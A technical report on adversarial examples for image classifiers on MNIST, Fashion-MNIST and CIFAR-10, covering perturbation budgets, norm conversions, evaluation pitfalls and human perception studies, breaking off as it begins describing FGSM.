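# Adversarial examples on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10: comparing the strength and transfer of standard attacks

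## The three image sets and what an attack on them measures

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. For images, this usually means changing the pixel values slightly. A person still sees a 7 or an ankle boot, but the classifier gives a different answer. Researchers have devised dozens of attacks, which are procedures for finding such changes, and have tried most of them on the same three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

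Adversarial examples became widely known in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that small computed changes to images made deep neural networks badly misclassify them. Their method searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and it worked on AlexNet and QuocNet, two of the best image classifiers of the day, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

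All three sets have ten classes and 10,000 test images, but they differ in how hard they are to classify and in how many pixel values an attack can change. Comparing percentages across sets therefore means little without accounting for both differences.

### MNIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected the handwriting for the MNIST digits in two batches, a tidy one from Census Bureau employees, meant for training, and a messier one from high-school students, meant for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain on the dataset's web page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, that they mixed the two because conclusions should not depend on which batch a model learns from. They scaled each digit to fit a 20×20-pixel box and centred it in a 28×28 field, so each image has 784 grey values. The training set has 60,000 images and the test set has 10,000, and no writer appears in both.

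NIST's originals were pure black and white. The grey levels in MNIST are a by-product of the scaling, and the background has the value 0. (The web page describes 0 as white and 255 as black, while many programs display the digits the other way round, white on black. The stored numbers are the same.)

Attacking only the first thousand MNIST test images saves time, but they all come from what appears to be the harder half of the test set. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the digits back to their NIST sources and found that the first 5,001 appear to have been written by high-school students. 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999, which are so clean that they contribute little to the total test error. LeCun and colleagues' page instead describes the first 5,000 as the cleaner and easier half.

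Ordinary models classify nearly all MNIST test images correctly. In Yadav and Bottou's experiments, a variant of LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s, gets 0.82% of them wrong. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the best models as missing only a few pathological digits, and *Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) treats the set as a basic sanity check.

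### Fashion-MNIST

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), at the online retailer Zalando, created Fashion-MNIST because MNIST was so easy. They noted that accuracy on the digits had already passed 99.7%, but people kept using them because the files are small and every machine-learning library can load them. Fashion-MNIST replaces the pictures and keeps everything else the same: 28×28 grey images, ten classes, 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the same file format. To switch, a user only has to change the address from which the program fetches the data.

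The Fashion-MNIST images are shop photographs of 70,000 products, from T-shirts and trousers to sandals and bags. Xiao and colleagues trimmed each thumbnail, shrank its longer side to 28 pixels, sharpened it, centred it and inverted the brightness, so that the pale studio background became dark, as in MNIST. They left out white products, which would have contrasted too little with the background. Unlike a pen stroke, a garment has shading and texture inside its outline, and several of the classes (shirt, T-shirt, pullover, coat) look much alike at this size. One of the classifiers they ran on both sets, a support vector machine, scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

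### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs from the web. Alex Krizhevsky, who made it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes it as a labelled subset of a much larger collection called 80 million tiny images. According to the UCI archive, the larger collection's owners have since retracted it over possibly sensitive content. CIFAR-10 is still in use. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images for each class: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

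Each image is 32×32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 3,072 values. Some papers, including *Beware the Black-Box*, give the size as 1,024, which is the number of pixels. The relevant count here is 3,072 because an attack can change the three colours separately.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of real photographs, but CIFAR-10's are smaller. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) gives 1,281,167 training images for ImageNet.

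### What ordinary models score

The cleanest way to compare the three sets is to train the same networks on all of them. *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) did this with several ResNets, a standard type of image network with the number of layers in its name. Of the two in the table below, ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million adjustable weights and ResNet-110 about 1.7 million. Isong (2025), in *Building Efficient Lightweight CNN Models*, used the same training recipe on each set for a much smaller network, with 14,862 weights for the two grey sets and fewer than 20,000 for CIFAR-10.

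| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | handwritten digits | clothing, shoes, bags | animals and vehicles |
| Image size | 28×28, grey | 28×28, grey | 32×32, colour |
| Input values | 784 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Training / test images | 60,000 / 10,000 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| ResNet-18 accuracy | 99.80% | 94.78% | 90.27% |
| ResNet-110 accuracy | 99.28% | 95.32% | 95.08% |
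| Isong's tiny network | 99% | 89% | 65% |

The tiny network is as accurate as anyone needs on MNIST but misclassifies a third of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Among the larger networks, the choice of design hardly affects accuracy on MNIST but changes it by almost five percentage points on CIFAR-10. Networks with the same name can also differ in design and accuracy. The ResNet-18 in the table has a design meant for ImageNet, while *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports about 93% accuracy for a ResNet-18 from a popular collection of CIFAR-10 code.

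Good accuracy on CIFAR-10 also now takes very little computing time. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reached 96% in 46.3 seconds on one graphics processor. An undefended model (one trained on ordinary images only) with 75% or 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before any attack is therefore weak by current standards, and readers of a comparison that uses one have reason to ask why it was chosen.

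### Logits, loss and the input gradient

A classifier for any of these sets takes the 784 or 3,072 numbers in an image and outputs ten scores, called logits, one per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function, the usual way to convert logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten results.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one image. The common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

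Training calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Most attacks on these sets use the same calculation but keep the weights fixed and find how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. These responses form the input gradient, a list of 784 or 3,072 numbers. If the entry for one pixel is 2, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, and lowering it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about the same amount. Changing a single pixel has little effect, but an attack can change every pixel at once, each in the direction that raises the loss.

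The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, so a long step may raise the loss by less than expected from the gradient. Wiyatno and colleagues also point out that a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label, because another logit must still exceed the correct one.

The numbers also depend on the pixel scale. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of attacks on Fashion-MNIST, scales the stored pixel values to between 0 and 1 without normalizing them further, so its gradients are with respect to these values. Other studies also shift and rescale the values before passing them to the network, so a change of 0.1 in the network's input corresponds to a different change in the 0-to-1 pixel values. This report uses pixel values from 0 to 1 unless otherwise noted.

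### The limit on the change

An attack is only meaningful if it limits how much the image can change. Otherwise, an attacker could redraw a 3 as an 8, and the classifier would be right to call it an 8. Wiyatno and colleagues write the usual condition as d(x′, x) < ε with ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x), where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, d measures the distance between them, and ŷ is the label the model gives. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attack may make.

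Researchers nearly always measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance in 784 or 3,072 dimensions. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8 in ℓ2. Turning one background pixel fully on is a change of 1 in both. The faint overall shift is therefore the smaller change in ℓ∞ but the larger in ℓ2, so an attack's budget is meaningful only if its norm is stated.

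Neither norm accurately models what people notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the ℓ∞ limit as a natural starting point and left better measures of visual similarity to later research. Their paper did much to make that limit standard.

A fixed-budget attack, such as FGSM or PGD, takes the limit ε as given and looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss. A smallest-perturbation attack, such as DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the size of that change is the result. In both cases, every pixel value in the altered image must stay between 0 and 1.

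### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it attacks. A transfer attack computes the altered images on one model, the surrogate, and then tries them on another, the target, without using the target's gradients. This can work because adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, a property called transferability. The wider term "black-box" covers any attack in which the attacker sees only a model's outputs. Wiyatno and colleagues consider black-box attacks more realistic, since attackers rarely know a system's internals, and regard white-box attacks as the way to measure the worst case.

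An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Here, "target" on its own means the attacked model, not the desired label. Untargeted success can be trivial. Wiyatno and colleagues mention Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two similar dog breeds in ImageNet that a model easily confuses. Calling a T-shirt a shirt on Fashion-MNIST is a similar mistake. Attacks in the following sections are untargeted unless otherwise stated.

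The attacked model may also have a defence. The most important one is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a nested problem, in which the attack looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most and training adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. Some other defences merely produce gradient masking, where the model's gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist within the budget, so the model looks more robust than it is.

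### Two ways to count success

Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack reduces that to 4,500. Its robust accuracy, the share of *all* test images still classified correctly, is 45%. The attack success rate, the share of *initially correct* images that the attack turned into errors, is 4,500 out of 9,000, or 50%. This rate excludes the 1,000 images the model misclassified before the attack.

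One figure converts into the other if the accuracy before the attack is known:

attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ accuracy before the attack)

The distinction is very small on MNIST, where the models classify almost every image correctly before the attack, and it grows with the difficulty of the set. An attack with a 50% success rate leaves the ResNet-18 in the table with 49.9% robust accuracy on MNIST, and leaves Isong's network with 32.5% on CIFAR-10. Judged by robust accuracy alone, the attack would seem much stronger on CIFAR-10, even though it overturned the same share of correct answers on both sets.

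One weakness of the success rate is that two models' rates can refer to different images. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) counts only the images a model classified correctly before the attack, and notes that this group may differ from model to model. The simplest remedy is to publish the accuracy before the attack as well. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) does so on MNIST, measuring accuracy on the unmodified images and then under FGSM and PGD at each budget up to 0.30.

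If the model already misclassifies an image, an attack that pushes it across the nearest class boundary may accidentally correct the error, as Wiyatno and colleagues observe. A careful evaluation therefore leaves such images unchanged and counts them as errors.

Chance also affects the results, particularly when a slow attack runs on only part of the test set. By the formula that Yadav and Bottou use for test errors, a robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about one percentage point on 10,000 images and by about three on 1,000. Comparing two attacks on the same model and the same images is more precise, since only the images on which they disagree count. If, out of 1,000 images, attack A alone breaks 40 and attack B alone breaks 10, the two robust accuracies differ by three points and their separate error margins overlap. The difference of 30 images is still significant by the paired test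 that Yadav and Bottou devised for comparing classifiers, because it exceeds 1.7 × √50, or about 12.

Each of these figures is for one model under one attack. If the attack fails on an image, another attack may still find a change within the same budget that fools the model, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

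## Choosing the perturbation budget and converting it between datasets

Most attacks on MNIST use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.1, and most attacks on CIFAR-10 use 8/255, or about 0.031. Each stored pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps of brightness and 0.3 is about 76. With a budget of 0.3, an attack on MNIST can change each pixel almost ten times as much as the usual attack on CIFAR-10, so their success rates are for very different amounts of allowed change.

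Nobody seems to have derived the customary perturbation budgets from anything. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list them as 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and knew of no published reason for these values. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still calls 8/255 the most common case for CIFAR-10. Researchers differ about which value is normal for MNIST. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, take 0.1 as typical, but the best-known adversarially trained MNIST model, from Mądry's group, uses 0.3.

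Fashion-MNIST has no standard budget. Risse and colleagues tested a model trained against perturbations of up to 0.1, the same limit its developers used for their MNIST model. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) used budgets of at most 16/255, or about 0.063. A budget of 0.1 is a reasonable default, but a comparison that uses it should also include other budgets.

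Researchers agree even less on ℓ2 budgets. For MNIST, Risse and colleagues give 0.3 as an example, while *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) includes a model trained at 2. For CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues treat 0.1 as typical, while the public leaderboard RobustBench uses 0.5. Fashion-MNIST has no customary ℓ2 budget.

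### Converting between ℓ∞ and ℓ2

If an attack changes each of an image's d values by exactly ε, the squared changes add up to dε², and their square root is ε√d. No change within the ℓ∞ budget can have a larger ℓ2 norm. The square root of 784 is 28, and the square root of 3,072 is 55.4, so the largest ℓ2 changes are:

- MNIST at 0.3: 0.3 × 28 = 8.4
- Fashion-MNIST at 0.1: 0.1 × 28 = 2.8
- CIFAR-10 at 8/255: 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74

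Measured this way, the usual MNIST budget is a little under five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, compared with almost ten times in ℓ∞. The ratio is smaller because a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values to change.

An ℓ2 budget has no single ℓ∞ equivalent. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an attack can change every value by 0.009 (about two steps on the 0–255 brightness scale) or change a single value by 0.5. Converting a budget therefore only gives a level of robustness that the model is guaranteed to have. A model that withstands every ℓ2 change up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 also withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255, because the first set of changes contains the second. But a model that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 is only guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

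The figure of 8.4 for MNIST is also higher than most attacks reach, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose an attack tries to move every pixel by the full 0.3, some up and some down. A black pixel already has the value 0, so the attack has to cancel any downward move. This step is called clipping. Most of an MNIST image is black. The 20×20 box that holds the digit leaves at least 49% of the field empty, and the thin strokes leave much of the box empty too, for a total of about 81%. If half of the moves at black pixels point downward, 40.5% of all moves disappear, and the ℓ2 size of the rest is

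0.3 × √(784 × 0.595) = 6.5

The exact share of black pixels hardly matters here, since 75% would give 6.6 and 85% would give 6.4. The assumption that half of the changes darken pixels matters more, because a real attack takes its directions from the gradient. If an attack brightened every black pixel and darkened every white one, clipping would not reduce the perturbation, so 8.4 is still the maximum.

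Fashion-MNIST images, like MNIST images, have a black background, and clipping cancels any change that would push a black pixel below zero. If the background fills half the image and the attack pushes half of those pixels down, clipping reduces the L2 norm of a perturbation with ε = 0.1 from 2.8 to 2.4. Clipping matters much less on CIFAR-10, where fewer pixel values are at 0 or 255 and the perturbation changes each value by only 8/255.

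### Four ways to match a budget

A researcher who has attacked CIFAR-10 at 8/255 can choose an equivalent budget for MNIST in at least four ways, which give different values.

The simplest rule, which Pan and Zufelt follow, is **equal ε**, so the MNIST budget is also 8/255, or 0.031. The attacker can change each pixel by the same number of brightness levels on every dataset, but the rule doesn't account for the number of pixels or how strongly the pictures stand out from their background.

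**Equal ℓ2 size.** The largest ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 is 1.74. Dividing this by 28, the square root of the number of pixels in an MNIST image, gives an ℓ∞ budget of 0.062 for MNIST, twice the CIFAR-10 budget. Correcting for clipping as above raises it to about 0.08.

A budget can be converted between datasets by keeping it the same share of the distance between classes. Changing each pixel by up to 0.1 is a small perturbation if a 3 and an 8 differ by 0.9 at some pixel, but a large one if they differ by no more than 0.2 at any pixel. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest such distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 14.8% of 0.212, and the same share of 0.737 gives an MNIST budget of 0.109, which is close to the smaller of the two customary budgets.

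Risse and colleagues made the same measurement on samples of 10,000 images and included Fashion-MNIST. Their smallest distances are 0.88 for MNIST, 0.36 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10. These are a little higher than Yang and colleagues' figures, as one would expect, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a very close pair. By Risse and colleagues' figures, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 0.102 on MNIST and 0.042 on Fashion-MNIST.

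One problem with this rule is that the smallest distance depends on a single pair of images. Yang and colleagues found the same picture under more than one label in a set of house-number photographs, and keeping it would have made the smallest distance zero. The order of the datasets also depends on the norm. In ℓ2, Risse and colleagues' smallest distances are 3.61 for CIFAR-10, 3.03 for MNIST and 2.00 for Fashion-MNIST, so CIFAR-10 moves from having the smallest distance of the three to having the largest.

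*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) rejects the ℓ∞ distance on the grounds that it is nearly always close to 1, and instead averages the closest tenth of the ℓ2 distances. The objection is fair for MNIST but wrong for the nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10, where even the most isolated image in Risse and colleagues' sample was within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.70 of an image from another class.

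Class distance is also a poor guide to what models can learn to withstand. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) trained models on randomly altered images. On CIFAR-10, the best results came from alterations less than a fifth the size of the separation between classes, and on a simple two-dimensional problem they came from alterations about twice that separation. The paper had predicted that the best size would match the separation.

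Choosing budgets that make changes equally visible on each dataset is perhaps closest to the original purpose of a budget, because Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed changes to capture what people perceive as similar. This rule is also the hardest to apply, because the available measurements of visibility come from larger photographs.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people examples of altered images so they knew what to look for, then asked them whether photographs of birds, 224 pixels across, had been altered. People rarely noticed the smallest changes, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered photographs side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible)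 to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. The two results are compatible, since people can often see a change at 8/255 without being much bothered by it.

The evidence for MNIST is too weak to support a precise conversion. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) concludes that people are more sensitive to pixel changes in MNIST than in CIFAR-10, which would put the matching MNIST budget below 0.031. Grey specks plausibly stand out more on a plain black background than on fur or leaves. But the paper bases its conclusion on larger perceptual distances in MNIST, and the distances it reports for its own attack are smaller there (44.78, against 51.98 for CIFAR-10).

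| Budget equivalent to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ε | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Equal ℓ2 size, before clipping | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Equal share of class distance (Risse and colleagues) | 0.102 | 0.042 |
| Equal visibility | probably below 0.031 | unknown |
| Customary budget | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.1 |

None of these rules converts the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 to 0.3 on MNIST. Converting 0.3 to CIFAR-10 gives 77/255 by equal ε, 39/255 by equal ℓ2 size and 22/255 by Yang and colleagues' class distances, all far above 8/255.

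A budget of 0.3 probably remains in use because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is at most 0.3 and a white one is at least 0.7, so a network can recover nearly the whole digit by checking which pixels are above 0.5. Networks can therefore learn to withstand 0.3 on MNIST, which makes it useful for testing defences, but this does not mean the change is small in any other sense.

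Which rule to use depends on the claim. Comparing two attacks on MNIST alone requires no conversion. Anyone who claims that Fashion-MNIST is easier to attack than MNIST needs to specify whether the comparison uses the same ε or the same share of the class distance, because the result may differ between the two.

### Testing more than one budget

Because no single conversion is right, it is safer to report results over a range of budgets. However, Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

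Their own CIFAR-10 experiment shows that the choice of budget can change which defense performs best. At 1/255, an adversarially trained network had the lowest error under attack of four defended networks, 38%. At 8/255, its error was the highest of the four, 92%, and the lowest was 73%, from a network that had 43% error at 1/255. Both budgets are common in published work.

Models can also adapt to the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues plotted the error of their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models against ε and found that both curves changed slope near 0.1, the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues note that an MNIST model trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. Testing such a model at exactly its training budget will make it look more robust than it is.

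For undefended models, the usual budgets are often too large to show which attack is stronger. Redgrave and Czajka's undefended CIFAR-10 networks kept about 6% accuracy at 2/255 and none at 8/255. If every attack succeeds on every image, the comparison has to use a budget of 1/255 or 2/255, or attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation.

### When a budget is too large

At ε = 0.5, an attack can turn every pixel of every image the same middle grey. A classifier can then only give all 10,000 test images the same label, which is right for about a tenth of them, so no model can have much more than 10% robust accuracy at this budget. If an evaluation reports 40%, the attack has failed to find perturbations that the budget allows.

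Two images of different classes can become identical at a much lower budget, half the distance between them. The attack moves each image halfway toward the other, and the classifier must then misclassify one of them. By Yang and colleagues' distances, this first becomes possible at 0.37 on MNIST and at 0.106, or 27 steps, on CIFAR-10. For Fashion-MNIST, Risse and colleagues' figure gives a limit of 0.18.

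Just past the limit, only the closest pair is affected, so the best possible robust accuracy falls slowly. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to copy MNIST's 0.3 to Fashion-MNIST, where 0.1 is well inside the limit and 0.3 is well outside it. In ℓ2, the limits from Risse and colleagues' distances are 1.5 for MNIST, 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.8 for CIFAR-10, so an ℓ2 budget of 2 on MNIST looks too large.

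#### Changes that alter the true label

These limits are optimistic because they depend only on images in the dataset. A picture that a person would call an 8 may be much closer to a given 3 than any 8 in MNIST.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for digits that could be altered within the budget so that people would read them as a different digit. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program found the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

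| Share of digits that people relabelled | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by the program | 21% | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 26% | 88% |

So at MNIST's most common budget, 0.3, at least a fifth of the digits can be changed into images that truly show a different digit. The true share is probably higher, since both methods were fairly crude. A model that never changes its answer within that budget would be wrong about all of these.

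One of the models they tested had a mathematical proof that it kept the right answer on 87% of test images for any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it wrongly assumed that a change of 0.4 never alters the right answer.

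A smaller budget reduces the problem but does not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found that, on these altered digits, even models trained to withstand changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

This matters more for judging defences than for comparing attacks. An ordinary attack succeeds when it changes the model's prediction, whereas in these images the correct label changes and the prediction stays the same. A failed attack at 0.3 or 0.4 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model classified the perturbed digit correctly.

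#### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

A change of eight brightness steps can make a horse look like something else. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled each of the 2,629 altered images that the model got wrong, and the three people later labelled the originals too.

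On average, the three people did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the model's errors and 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

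If those 727 images are left out, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is large compared with the gains that new defences usually report. This model, for example, set a record by about three points. The figure of 727 is best read as a rough estimate, because the raters were few and belonged to the team, and GPT-4 scored only 44% on these images.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports something similar for CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. He showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled a defended model with perturbations of at most 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most people identified the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain. This is weak evidence because it rests on only two images and a short list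 of classes, and Fort, who helped invent the defence, had some interest in its errors looking reasonable.

Both results concern defended models, and the rate for undefended ones may differ. To fool a robust model, an attack has to change features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images computed against undefended models fooled people only when those people had to answer quickly. A budget of 8/255 therefore probably does not change the true label in attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 models.

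Larger budgets are harder to justify. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Those values are close to 27/255, the budget at which the nearest pair of training images can both be changed into the same image.

### How image size and contrast change what a budget means

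Pan and Zufelt ran the most direct test of using the same budget across datasets. They attacked undefended networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the same four white-box attacks and the same four ℓ∞ budgets (2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255). They also varied the size and contrast of the images. Their largest budget is about a fifth of the usual 0.3 on MNIST, so their attacks on MNIST were much gentler than most.

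Pan and Zufelt shrank the images to half their width and height, or enlarged them to double. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, every attack was less successful on the 14×14 images than on the larger ones, with one exception. The ε√d rule predicts this direction. At ε = 16/255, the largest ℓ2 change is 0.9 for a 14×14 image, 1.8 for a 28×28 image and 3.5 for a 56×56 image. Doubling a digit's width and height adds no information about which digit it is, but gives the attack four times as many values to change. Pan and Zufelt also suggest this explanation, along with the possibility that networks overfit less on smaller images, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

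Shrinking the images hurt on the harder CIFAR-100, where the original 32×32 size did best, presumably because 16×16 pixels are too few to tell 100 classes apart. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. The resized networks never got above 65% accuracy when trained from scratch, so Pan and Zufelt started them from the weights of the 32×32 network, which may have left them easier to attack. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was at most 3.1% at every size, too low to show a trend.

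They also tried two defences that smooth the image before classifying it, one of which was JPEG compression. With these defences, larger images usually did better at small budgets because they had more detail to spare, but they often lost this advantage at 16/255.

The contrast experiment is more useful for comparing datasets. Pan and Zufelt halved or doubled the contrast of every image and trained a new network for each setting. All three MNIST networks had about 98% accuracy before any attack. Under attack at 2/255, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others. With FGSM at 16/255, the gap grew to 33 points.

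A little algebra shows why. Halving the contrast moves each pixel value x halfway towards some middle value m, giving m + (x − m)/2. The attack then adds a change δ. Now suppose that the network begins by restoring the contrast, which it can do in its first layer by doubling its weights and adjusting a constant. After this step the pixel value is

m + 2 × ((x − m)/2 + δ) = x + 2δ

Halving the contrast while keeping ε fixed resembles doubling the budget, because the perturbation becomes twice as large relative to the image's contrast. A network trained on half-contrast images should therefore score roughly the same at 8/255 as a normal one at 16/255. The match won't be exact, because the new network may learn something different, and because black pixels are no longer at 0, so the attack has more room to darken them.

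Doubling the contrast is not equivalent to halving the budget, because many pixel values would go beyond 0 or 1 and must be clipped, which destroys shading. This loss may be why doubled contrast usually helped in these experiments but sometimes hurt on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

The same reasoning applies between datasets. MNIST digits have close to the maximum possible contrast, while many CIFAR-10 photographs have low contrast, such as a brown animal against a similar brown background. The same ε is a larger share of the useful signal in these photographs, so a higher success rate on CIFAR-10 at equal ε is partly due to the difference in contrast.

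### Applying ε on the right scale

All of these conversions assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Many programs normalise the pixels by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and it is easy to apply ε to the normalised values by mistake.

For CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is about 0.25. If the attack adds 8/255 after normalisation, the pixel value changes by only 0.0314 × 0.25 = 0.0078, or 2/255, which is a quarter of the reported budget. On MNIST, where the standard deviation is about 0.31, a reported budget of 0.3 is really about 0.09. To attack normalised values correctly, the program has to divide ε by the standard deviation before applying it, separately for each colour channel if the three deviations differ.

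Clipping can fail in the same way. After MNIST normalisation, a black pixel has the value −0.42 and a white one 2.82. If a program clips these values to between 0 and 1, black becomes 0.13 and white becomes 0.44 on the original pixel scale. Clipping alone therefore changes the white strokes by 0.56, almost twice the usual budget.

Resizing causes a related error. Some networks expect images 224 pixels wide, so the program enlarges each CIFAR-10 photograph sevenfold in each dimension. If the attack works on the enlarged copy, a budget of 8/255 still lets each value change by eight steps, but the largest ℓ2 change rises from 1.74 to 12.2. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes stricter, because on the enlarged copy it allows only as much change per value as 0.07 on the original. The attack should change the 32×32 image and treat the enlargement as part of the model.

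Experienced researchers make mistakes with budgets too. In 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that cut the accuracy of the defence Fort had helped to invent to almost zero at 8/255. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, but after the first, each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort reran the code, the total change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. Two of the researchers promptly acknowledged the error.

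With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. But he used a stronger version of the defence than the one in the original attack, so the budget error may not account for the whole difference.

Measuring the finished perturbation catches all of these errors. Once the adversarial images are converted back to the original size and to pixel values from 0 to 1, their largest pixel difference from the original images should be no more than ε, apart from rounding. A budget of 0.1 is 25.5 steps in an 8-bit image, so saving to an 8-bit file can add half a step. For an ℓ2 attack, the limit applies to the ℓ2 norm of each image's difference instead. If the largest difference is well below ε on every image, that also suggests an error, since fixed-budget ℓ∞ attacks normally change at least one pixel by the full ε.

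## How the standard gradient attacks work and how to set them

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget can give very different robust accuracies on the same model, because one searches more thoroughly than the other. Most comparisons on the three datasets draw on the same six attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. The compute they use is easiest to compare in gradient evaluations, each of which consists of a forward pass through the network to get the logits and a backward pass to get the input gradient.

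### FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the formula

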